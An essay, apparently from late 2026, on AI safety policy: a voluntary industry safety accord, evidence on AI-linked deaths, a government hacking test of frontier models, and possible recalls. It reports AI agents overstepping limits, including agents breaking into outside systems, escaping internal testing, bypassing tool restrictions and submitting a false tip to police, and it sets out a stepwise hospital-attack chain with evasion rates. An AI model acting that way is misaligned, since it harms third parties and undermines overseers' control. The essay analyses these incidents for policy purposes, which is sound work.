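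On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. According to Duball, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The report supported the critics' case better than their own arguments did. OpenAI already had employees doing roughly what the accord's internal team is supposed to do, and their managers overruled them. A board committee might have listened, but its members also answer to shareholders who want the next model soon, and the accord would not penalize them for siding with the managers.

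The White House had also tried voluntary promises before. In July 2023, under President Biden, it announced safety commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In that announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, which Congress never passed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets of commitments, and three of those four reported incidents with their agents in the summer of 2026. This record gives a reason to doubt that "over time" will mean soon, though it doesn't prove that the earlier promises were worthless, because nobody can say what the companies would have done without them.

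The people involved disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Two weeks earlier he had promoted the idea that they should pay for the harm they cause, but none of the four commitments deals with compensation.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

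Defenders of the accord could point first to its speed. Six companies agreed on a text within weeks of the September warnings, while Congress had debated for years. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step", although he thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained open (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Johnson said that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A detailed law might also become obsolete. For example, a law passed in August that relied on reading models' chains of thought would have depended on a method that OpenAI's chief scientist described in September as less and less reliable.

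This is a good argument against writing technical methods into a statute. But Congress could enact the accord's four commitments almost word for word, since they mention no methods, and let an agency update the details. Trump did not seem eager for such a law. On the morning of the signing, he vowed never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and Rugaber and colleagues report that he refused to support calls for guardrails.

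Critics also feared that regulation would stifle innovation, even as the companies themselves were asking for safety measures, Revell (2026) reported on 16 September in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*. Vance said at the White House that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump, too, argued that the accord balanced progress with safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, added that companies also need freedom to invent better safety methods.

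Some kinds of rules have real drawbacks. A review that holds back every model for a year would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. An audit that costs $20 million would hardly matter to OpenAI but could put a start-up with $50 million in the bank out of business. Lawmakers can protect start-ups by exempting small developers, although these are also the developers least able to pay for a disaster.

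The objection is much weaker against a law requiring only what the companies had already promised. If they intend to carry out the audits anyway, a legal duty adds some paperwork and a few officials' salaries. If the duty would cost them much more than that, they were presumably not planning to do the audits, and the public is less safe than the accord suggests. Duball quotes Huang as telling reporters, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." He meant this as praise for the industry, but if he is right, binding safety rules need not hold back innovation.

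Defenders of the accord could reply that a legal duty leads employees to write less down, because a regulator may read it, and leads lawyers to care more about proving compliance than finding faults. METR had a similar worry when it investigated OpenAI. Regulators can reduce this problem by protecting companies that report their own failures, but they would have to plan for it.

Trump described AI as a race that one country would win, with no "second place". The fear of losing to China is reasonable. If American companies have to slow down and Chinese ones do not, China could end up with the most capable systems, and American rules would not apply to them. National regulation alone cannot resolve this concern.

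The seriousness of the worry depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. A month-long audit would leave American companies eleven months ahead if they lead by a year, but it would use up most of a six-week lead. Trump said that same day that the United States was "leading by a lot"; if he is right, it would still be ahead after the audit. An agent that breaks into American companies doesn't help the United States stay ahead of China, and many of the precautions at issue hardly slow research. Running an existing monitor on a hacking test, for example, takes some computing power and someone to read the alerts.

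The two governments had also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before. Trump made clear that he wanted no more than that. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said, according to Rugaber and colleagues. In his boycott post, Marcus had called for a deal with China. He and Trump disagreed partly about timing, and Trump's reasoning is flawed because a country usually gets better terms while it is ahead.

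### OpenAI holds back a model

Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord. The halt is the best evidence for self-regulation.

Altman presented this as policy. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," he told CNBC the next day, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Basu reports that he also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

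OpenAI held back a product in a very competitive market, though no law required it to. A company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would not have done so. The decision also gives some support to the point about expertise, since OpenAI made it without waiting for a regulator, which knew the model less well and might have taken longer to decide.

But OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week. Its agents had caused the largest incident of the summer, it was facing a class action, and its president was about to meet Trump in front of the press. One decision made in those conditions is weak evidence of what the company will do when the pressure is lower, or when a rival is about to overtake it. Some of the pressure came from people who wanted lawsuits and binding rules, so self-regulation may work partly because companies fear something stricter. If so, promising them nothing stricter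 will come removes one of their reasons to behave well.

OpenAI also decided for itself how serious concerns had to be before it acted. It acted on inconvenient concerns in this case, but earlier in the year, according to the Times, its executives had received inconvenient warnings and pressed on. Nobody outside the company could have known in advance whether it would act, and that would still be true under the accord. If the law had required OpenAI to report serious safety concerns, a regulator would at least have heard about both cases.

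Finally, holding back a release protects customers and the people their agents might harm, but OpenAI could still test the model internally, and its earlier agents had escaped during internal testing.

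## What the evidence says about AI and deaths

Holding back a model in September was worth the lost sales to OpenAI only if the model might have hurt someone. By then, people had already died after using AI products, though not in the kind of infrastructure attack that Marcus warned about on Fox Business.

To blame a product for a death, one has to show that the person would probably have lived without it. This is fairly easy when a car drives into a truck in plain view, and very hard when someone dies by suicide after months of unhappiness. Researchers can sometimes get around this by comparing large groups. For example, they may be unable to tell which patients died because hackers shut down a hospital, but they can show that more patients died than usual.

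### Chatbots and suicide

The suicide Marcus mentioned to the Senate in May 2023 was that of a Belgian man the press called Pierre. For six weeks he had talked intensely with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on GPT-J, a freely available language model. In their last conversation he spoke of wanting to die, and the chatbot did not direct him to help. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot. Marcus was more careful in a post at the time. He thought any competent therapist would have seen the danger and urged immediate care, but wrote that "causality is murky" and that the man was clearly already vulnerable.

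Marcus had predicted a case of this kind in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. After Pierre's death he expected more, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands". This is a firmer forecast of deaths than anything he published about infrastructure in 2026. He was right that there would be more cases, but nobody has a count that could confirm the higher numbers.

A reader of that post asked what the chatbot had done that Goethe had not done in 1774, when his novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides. One answer is that a novelist can't know who is reading, while a chatbot receives the person's words, including a statement that they want to die, and bases its reply on them. The company can therefore prepare for such statements in a way a publisher can't, and it is reasonable to expect it to.

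The best-known American cases involve teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that its chatbots were designed "to gain his trust, to keep him and other children endlessly engaged", as Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

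Matthew Raine testified at the same hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). His 16-year-old son, Adam, died in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, and Adam's parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, but Raine testified that this did not happen in Adam's case, according to NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

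Even if OpenAI's count is right, it does not show that the safeguards worked. The company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can break down over a long conversation. Recommending a crisis line does not protect a user if the chatbot later helps with a suicide plan.

Families were still bringing new cases in 2026. One mother sued OpenAI over the death of her daughter, who had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). On 16 October, two weeks after Marcus's interview, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are the families' allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the danger because it grows as more people use chatbots and more lawyers look for such cases.

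The saved conversations are unusually good evidence of what happened in a person's last weeks. If they show that a chatbot responded badly to someone in danger, it is plausible that the chatbot contributed to the death, but they don't establish what the person would have done without it.

### A million conversations a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The percentage, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), sounds tiny. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the result:

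800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

Some of these people were probably not in danger. OpenAI warned that a system has to accept some false alarms to catch most cases of something so rare. For example, if 0.1 percent of users were really at risk, a system that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of everyone else would flag 0.09 percent of users correctly and almost 0.06 percent by mistake. It would flag about 0.15 percent of users in total, and about four in ten of those alarms would be false. The real error rate could be higher or lower.

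More importantly, the figure does not show causation. People who are already thinking about suicide may tell a chatbot, just as they may call a crisis line, and the number of calls does not show that crisis lines are dangerous.

Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on them, there would still be about 72,000 suicides a year among them, or 1,400 a week. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died because they used it every week. A person's use of ChatGPT before suicide is therefore not evidence that it contributed to the death, although what it wrote to them may be.

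By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. Either change would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in national statistics, so nobody can say with confidence whether chatbots have so far increased or reduced deaths.

There is some evidence of benefits. In testimony to a House committee, Wei (2025) cited research in which AI companions reduced loneliness over one week. Wei also cited a study of roughly 1,000 students who used the chatbot Replika, about 3 percent of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students were judging the effect on themselves, and the study had no comparison group, so this evidence has much the same weakness as the lawsuits.

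OpenAI's tests are more useful for deciding what a company should do. The company tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 77 percent of them, and the October version did so in 91 percent. OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, so the remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate the number of dangerous replies each week. But OpenAI made the improvement in about seven weeks, while hundreds of millions of people were using the weaker version. A regulator that required such a test could have asked for the improvement before release.

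### Cars whose drivers stopped watching

The clearest link between an AI product and deaths comes from cars. Tesla's Autopilot interprets camera images to steer and control the car's speed, while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road and take over when necessary. Its failures show that AI can kill, but they don't support Marcus's particular complaints about language models, because Autopilot is not generative AI.

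The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes of Teslas in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen, mostly by not paying attention. The agency concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, and that the car did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla had by then recalled more than two million cars to add stronger warnings, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether those warnings were enough.

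In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. His Tesla ran through an intersection and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old woman standing beside it. In August 2025, a federal jury found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Courts could similarly treat a chatbot as one of several causes of a death.

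The 13 crashes do not show that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. To test that, researchers would have to compare deaths per mile with and without it, on similar roads and with similar drivers. Autopilot is used mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so comparing it with all driving makes it look safer than it is.

### Medical advice

In October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier that year. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures and kept her alive. If the allegation is true, the link to her death may be easier to prove than in the suicide cases, because doctors know that reducing such medicine can cause fatal seizures. The court would still have to find out whether she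 followed the schedule and what her doctors had told her.

In a better-documented case, the patient survived. In 2025, doctors in Washington State reported that a 60-year-old man had consulted ChatGPT about removing salt from his diet and then replaced it with sodium bromide, which is poisonous in large amounts. He became paranoid, hallucinated and spent three weeks in the hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether he had asked about food or about something else, such as cleaning.

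An experiment led by Oxford researchers suggests how such accidents happen. They gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When given the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than the group without a chatbot. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from the several they got.

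The models in that experiment dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. The participants weren't actually ill, so the experiment can't be used to estimate deaths. But it does show that a product can give patients little help even when its model passes a medical exam, a problem that a safety review would miss if it tested only the model.

### Mistakes in war

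Military use of AI may already have caused more deaths than chatbots have, although the public evidence is thin. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), an opinion article, draws on a Bloomberg investigation of an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. American military staff reportedly fed their intelligence into Maven, an AI tool from Palantir, which let them choose targets in minutes instead of hours. They assumed that Maven would catch any errors, but it did not.

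The same article recounts a CNN report about a near miss. An American analyst used a chatbot to write about the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the resulting text falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Military planes had taken off to help intercept the ship before officials discovered the mistake.

The article goes too far in calling AI "directly responsible" for deaths in war, because it also reports that people chose to skip the checks that might have saved the girls. Still, the episode fits Marcus's old warning about trusting unreliable systems. It also shows a gap in his proposals, since the agency he wanted would not necessarily have authority over how an army uses AI.

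### What happens when hackers shut down a hospital

The best evidence on the danger to infrastructure comes from attacks by people. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into an organization's computers, lock its files and demand money to unlock them. Hospital staff may lose access to patients' records, X-rays and the machines that dispense drugs.

A week of less treatment might do little harm, because economists have found that American hospitals often treat patients more than they need. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) tested whether cyberattacks on hospitals kill patients, using billing records from Medicare, the government health insurance program mainly for people over 65. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They compared each hospital before and during the attack with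 hospitals in the same state that were too far away to receive its patients.

According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week, and deaths rose by 34 to 38 percent among patients who were already there when the attack began. It makes sense to look at these patients separately because ambulances may take the sickest new patients elsewhere during an attack, which would distort the comparison. The attack did not affect which hospital the existing patients had gone to.

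About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay, so the increase raises that to about 4 in 100. SecureWorld (2024) reported an estimate, from an earlier version of the research, of 42 to 67 Medicare patient deaths over the six years. That averages less than one death per attack. The total was probably higher, because the data did not include younger patients.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the subject, because the timing of an attack has little to do with how ill the patients are, but it comes from one research team and a limited number of attacks. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) described the evidence on health consequences as limited. In their draft, McGlave and colleagues also found no increase in deaths at neighboring hospitals, which took in most of the displaced patients.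 An attack on one hospital is therefore much less dangerous than an attack on every hospital in a city, which would leave patients nowhere to go.

Individual deaths are harder to attribute. In 2020, hackers disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and an ambulance had to take a dying woman to another city. Prosecutors considered a homicide charge but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In London, a hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test during a 2024 ransomware attack had contributed to a patient's death.

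Criminals have begun to use AI in cyberattacks. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that someone had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, and demand money from them. The attacker threatened to publish the data but did not lock the victims' computers, so hospitals could keep treating patients. No published study has yet linked a patient's death to a cyberattack that AI carried out or made possible.

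### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of how far AI can get by itself in a well-protected network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on an invented company's simulated computers. The designers had left a weak path for the models to find in the institute's earlier simulations, but they left none in this one. They spent five months building and securing the network, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

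Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. Its task was to take control of the Windows computers in the research department by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. The institute gave it no help beyond stating this goal. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

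| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model succeeded in all twelve runs. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, but if its real success rate were below 78 percent, it would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

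The test conditions helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results. The network's computers had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The institute had set up a router incorrectly, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and skip a stage of the attack. Zorz adds that the network was smaller and tidier than those of most real organizations, with no real users or cloud services.

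Some of these differences could make a real network easier to attack. A hospital with old software and thousands of busy employees has mistakes an intruder can exploit, and the institute had removed such mistakes from its test. A human expert guiding the model might also have done better than the model alone, but the institute did not test this.

A few months earlier, in September, the security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of targets and found no successful attacks on the fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the targets differed, but by December it was clear that Irregular's result was not a lasting limit.

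### From a break-in to a death

To kill someone through a hospital's computers, an AI agent would have to complete several steps in order. People have completed all of them, but the evidence for AI doing so gets weaker with each step.

| Step | What AI agents have done |
|---|---|
| Break into the network | Done, against real companies in July 2026 and in the Zero Energy test |
| Avoid the people watching it | Little tested; Zero Energy had no such people |
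| Reach the systems that patients depend on | Done only in simulations of other kinds of equipment |
| Keep them down until the staff can no longer cope | Not tested |
| Cause a death | No known case |

Irregular's tests of evasion, or avoiding detection, are useful for the second step. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52 percent of them, compared with 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Alert defenders may therefore have kept more of their advantage than the Zero Energy result suggests. Hugging Face, for example, cut off OpenAI's agents after two days.

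A simulation called Cooling Tower tests the third step by having a model attack the kind of control system that runs industrial machinery. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No earlier model had completed it. But a model that takes over a real plant's computers still has to get past mechanical safety valves, manual controls and operators who can shut the machinery down.

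Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. Suppose an attack has an 80 percent chance of getting in, and then, at each later step, a 50 percent chance of avoiding detection, a 30 percent chance of reaching vital systems, a 50 percent chance of keeping them down and a 50 percent chance of causing a death. The chance that a single attack kills someone is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03

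or 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the Zero Energy result matters even though it covers only the first step. If models had previously got in 40 percent of the time, doubling that figure doubles the final risk. Defenders can also halve the risk at any other step, for instance by keeping paper copies of patients' drug charts.

At $168 each, a hundred attacks would cost less than $17,000. If each independently had a 3 percent chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death would be about 95 percent. In practice, hospitals would warn each other after the first attacks, and the attacker would need a capable model without safeguards. The need for such a model may not protect hospitals for long, because freely available models have been only months behind the best ones.

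### The outages of November 2026

Just before the institute published its test, Americans saw how much they depend on a few computer systems. Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures the following week.

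The outages do not appear to have been the attack that Marcus had warned about. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government said there was "zero" sign that the outages were connected or that criminals had caused them, and that the companies also found no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its failure. Hackers breached a CIA system that month in a separate incident.

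AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the outages. It had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organizations rushed to install the fixes. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up properly afterward, and that this happened at the NSA. Hospitals face the same dilemma, because installing fixes slowly may give an attacker time to get in, while rushing may shut down their own records.

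The failure at the aviation agency also shows why an outage doesn't have to be deadly. When controllers can't rely on their systems, they keep planes on the ground, which costs airlines a lot of money but keeps passengers safe. Hospitals have no equivalent, because a patient on a ventilator can't wait four hours for the computers to come back.

### Lives saved, and the cost of waiting

A count of deaths caused by AI leaves out any lives it saves. Some of the best evidence that AI might save lives comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists read one group's X-rays with an AI program trained to recognize cancer, while two radiologists usually read each of the other group's X-rays without it.

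Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. That would mean finding 67 more cases at screening for every 1,000 women with cancer. The AI group had no more false alarms than the other group, and earlier results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

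The trial did not measure deaths. Finding a cancer early often helps, but some cancers grow too slowly to kill the patient, so the 67 extra cases can't be counted as 67 lives saved. The program is also a specialized tool that gives a doctor a second opinion. Its success is a good reason to use AI in screening, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's advice about epilepsy can be trusted.

Self-driving taxis may eventually save more lives, since about 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Researchers at Waymo, the largest operator, studied 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo was studying its own cars, but their crashes are on public record, and the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

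The study provides much weaker evidence about deaths alone. About 1.26 Americans die on the road per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause less than one death on average over the study's 56.7 million miles. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars beat that rate. Waymo has driven many more miles since the study, so better evidence should follow.

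If such products save lives, people will die when a regulator delays them. This is the strongest argument against the kind of review that Marcus proposed, and the history of medicine supports it. In 1981, the FDA approved the drug timolol for heart attack survivors and estimated that it could save at least 7,000 lives a year. If that was right, each year of delay before the approval had led to thousands of deaths. But twenty years earlier, the same agency had kept thalidomide off the American market while the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies abroad.

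Whether a review is worth the wait depends on how much good the product does, how long the review takes and how bad an undiscovered fault would be. Suppose a product would save 1,000 lives a year. A six-month review costs 500 lives. If there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that would kill 20,000 people, and the review has an even chance of finding it, the expected saving is

0.10 × 0.5 × 20,000 = 1,000 lives

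and the review is worth it. If the fault would kill only 2,000 people, the review saves 100 lives on average and costs 500, so it does more harm than good. A one-month review that was equally likely to find the fault would cost about 83 lives and would still be slightly worth it.

Regulators give more weight to deaths caused by a product they approved than to deaths a delayed product would have prevented, because the public can identify only the first group of victims. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long. Marcus's proposal to weigh benefits against risks would need some protection against this, such as a deadline for the regulator's decision.

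The objection is strongest for products with measured benefits, such as the Swedish screening program, and weaker for an agent with open access to the internet, since nobody has yet shown that releasing one saves lives. A law could treat the two differently, much as drug regulators already let some dying patients take medicines before trials are complete.

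## From the interview to December 2026: new incidents and new rules

On 9 October 2026, four days after the Fox Business report, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its AI in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies, but did not name them.

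The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipients of a false tip from an Anthropic model. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the company for taking two months to tell them. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, so the delay was actually almost twelve weeks.

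Anthropic thought these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. That is a fair assessment of the damage, but the company traced most of the cases to what it calls persistence: when Claude cannot finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agents had done the same on a far larger scale when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior rarer, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

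On 10 October, after The New York Times covered the disclosures, Marcus called for a recall of open-ended agents with internet access. He had long thought OpenAI was handling its agents badly, but seeing similar incidents at Anthropic convinced him that the current generation "simply cannot be trusted" and should come off the market until someone can fix it. He quoted David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, as saying that the industry's internal controls were "nowhere near what the world expects for a nuclear power facility". Marcus also dismissed the Trump administration's request that companies disclose more, comparing it to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes.

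Marcus's inference is reasonable, since the product becomes a more likely cause when two companies with different managers have the same problem. But the October cases added little support for it, because Anthropic had already disclosed worse ones in July. The companies also share some habits, such as testing agents near the live internet, so carelessness could still explain part of the pattern.

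### Could anyone order a recall?

American law on car recalls dates from 1966. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days. It must then notify the owners and repair the car, replace it or refund the price. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can investigate, hear its objections and order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. In the 1970s, courts accepted that the government could prove a defect by showing that a part had failed in a significant number of vehicles, even if the failures had not hurt anyone. A similar standard for AI would suit Marcus's argument, since agents have failed in many small ways but nobody has linked a death to their break-ins.

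The Consumer Product Safety Commission has comparable powers over household goods. Companies must report a dangerous defect within 24 hours, and after a hearing the commission can order them to stop selling the product and to repair it, replace it or give refunds. When the danger is immediate, it can ask a court to act sooner. But its powers cover "articles" that consumers use at home, at school or for recreation, and businesses buy many of the agents that worry Marcus. It is also unsettled whether software sold by itself is an article. The law deals with death, injury and illness rather than stolen data.

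Two other agencies could address part of the problem. The Food and Drug Administration can order recalls of software that counts as a medical device, but a general-purpose agent usually doesn't qualify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it once obtained something close to a recall. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement applied only to Rite Aid and came years after the alleged errors.

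No federal agency therefore has clear authority to order the recall Marcus wants. He asked the White House to impose one, but a president cannot create that power on his own. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorized it. The White House could stop federal agencies from using agents, or press the companies to withdraw them voluntarily, as it had pressed them to sign the accord.

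### Practical problems with a recall

A recall of AI agents "until they can be fixed" could last for years, because nobody has a fix that makes an agent respect its limits, whereas a carmaker usually knows how to replace defective brakes. Tesla's recall over Autopilot may be a better model, since the company sent out a software update while its customers kept driving. An AI company could similarly make its agents ask a person before they submit a form or run a command on a stranger's server. This would be easier than a car recall, because the company runs the agents on its own computers and can change them all at once, while many car owners ignore recall letters.

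A regulator would also have to define an "open-ended" agent. Marcus presumably doesn't mind a program that checks the weather, but a coding assistant that downloads software from public libraries is a harder case. Defining the product by what it can do would help. For example, the rule might cover any agent that can send commands to computers its user does not control.

Like a boycott, a recall from the market would not have prevented most of the known incidents, because they happened during tests and internal exercises. Anthropic's decision to cut web access during evaluations does more to reduce that danger than withdrawing Claude from customers would. The recall makes more sense as protection against what customers' agents might do next.

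Finally, companies can switch off only the models they run themselves, so anyone who has downloaded a freely available model can keep using it. A recall could therefore take better models away from the people defending against criminals while the criminals kept theirs. Later that month, defenders showed how much they had come to depend on those better models.

### "Black October"

In October, several groups of researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, that let an attacker take over the computer running a site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the flaw was 14 years old. Someone had noticed it in 2024, but nobody thought it mattered. One security team found it independently after giving a leading model little more than the instruction "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP".

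The PHP Foundation planned to release a patch on 21 October, before attackers could learn the details. The patch leaked more than six hours early, and Amazon reported that someone had been exploiting the flaw since 17 October. Website owners had to choose between shutting down and risking an attack. The Internet Archive went offline, used Claude to patch its older versions of PHP, tested the patches against simulated attacks and was back within a day. AI had helped to expose the Archive to the danger and then helped to protect it. A recall in September might have removed both the danger and the tool used to fix it, but it might also have left the flaw for a hostile government to find quietly.

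Security companies began to call the month "Black October". Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms. Most of the firms saw dramatic increases in breaches, many of them between 30 and 100 percent, compared with October 2025 or the rest of 2026.

| Firm | October 2026 |
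|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72 percent on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41 percent on a year earlier, but no more severe incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27 percent on a year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change on a year earlier |

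On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. The criminals were overstretched too, and when one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

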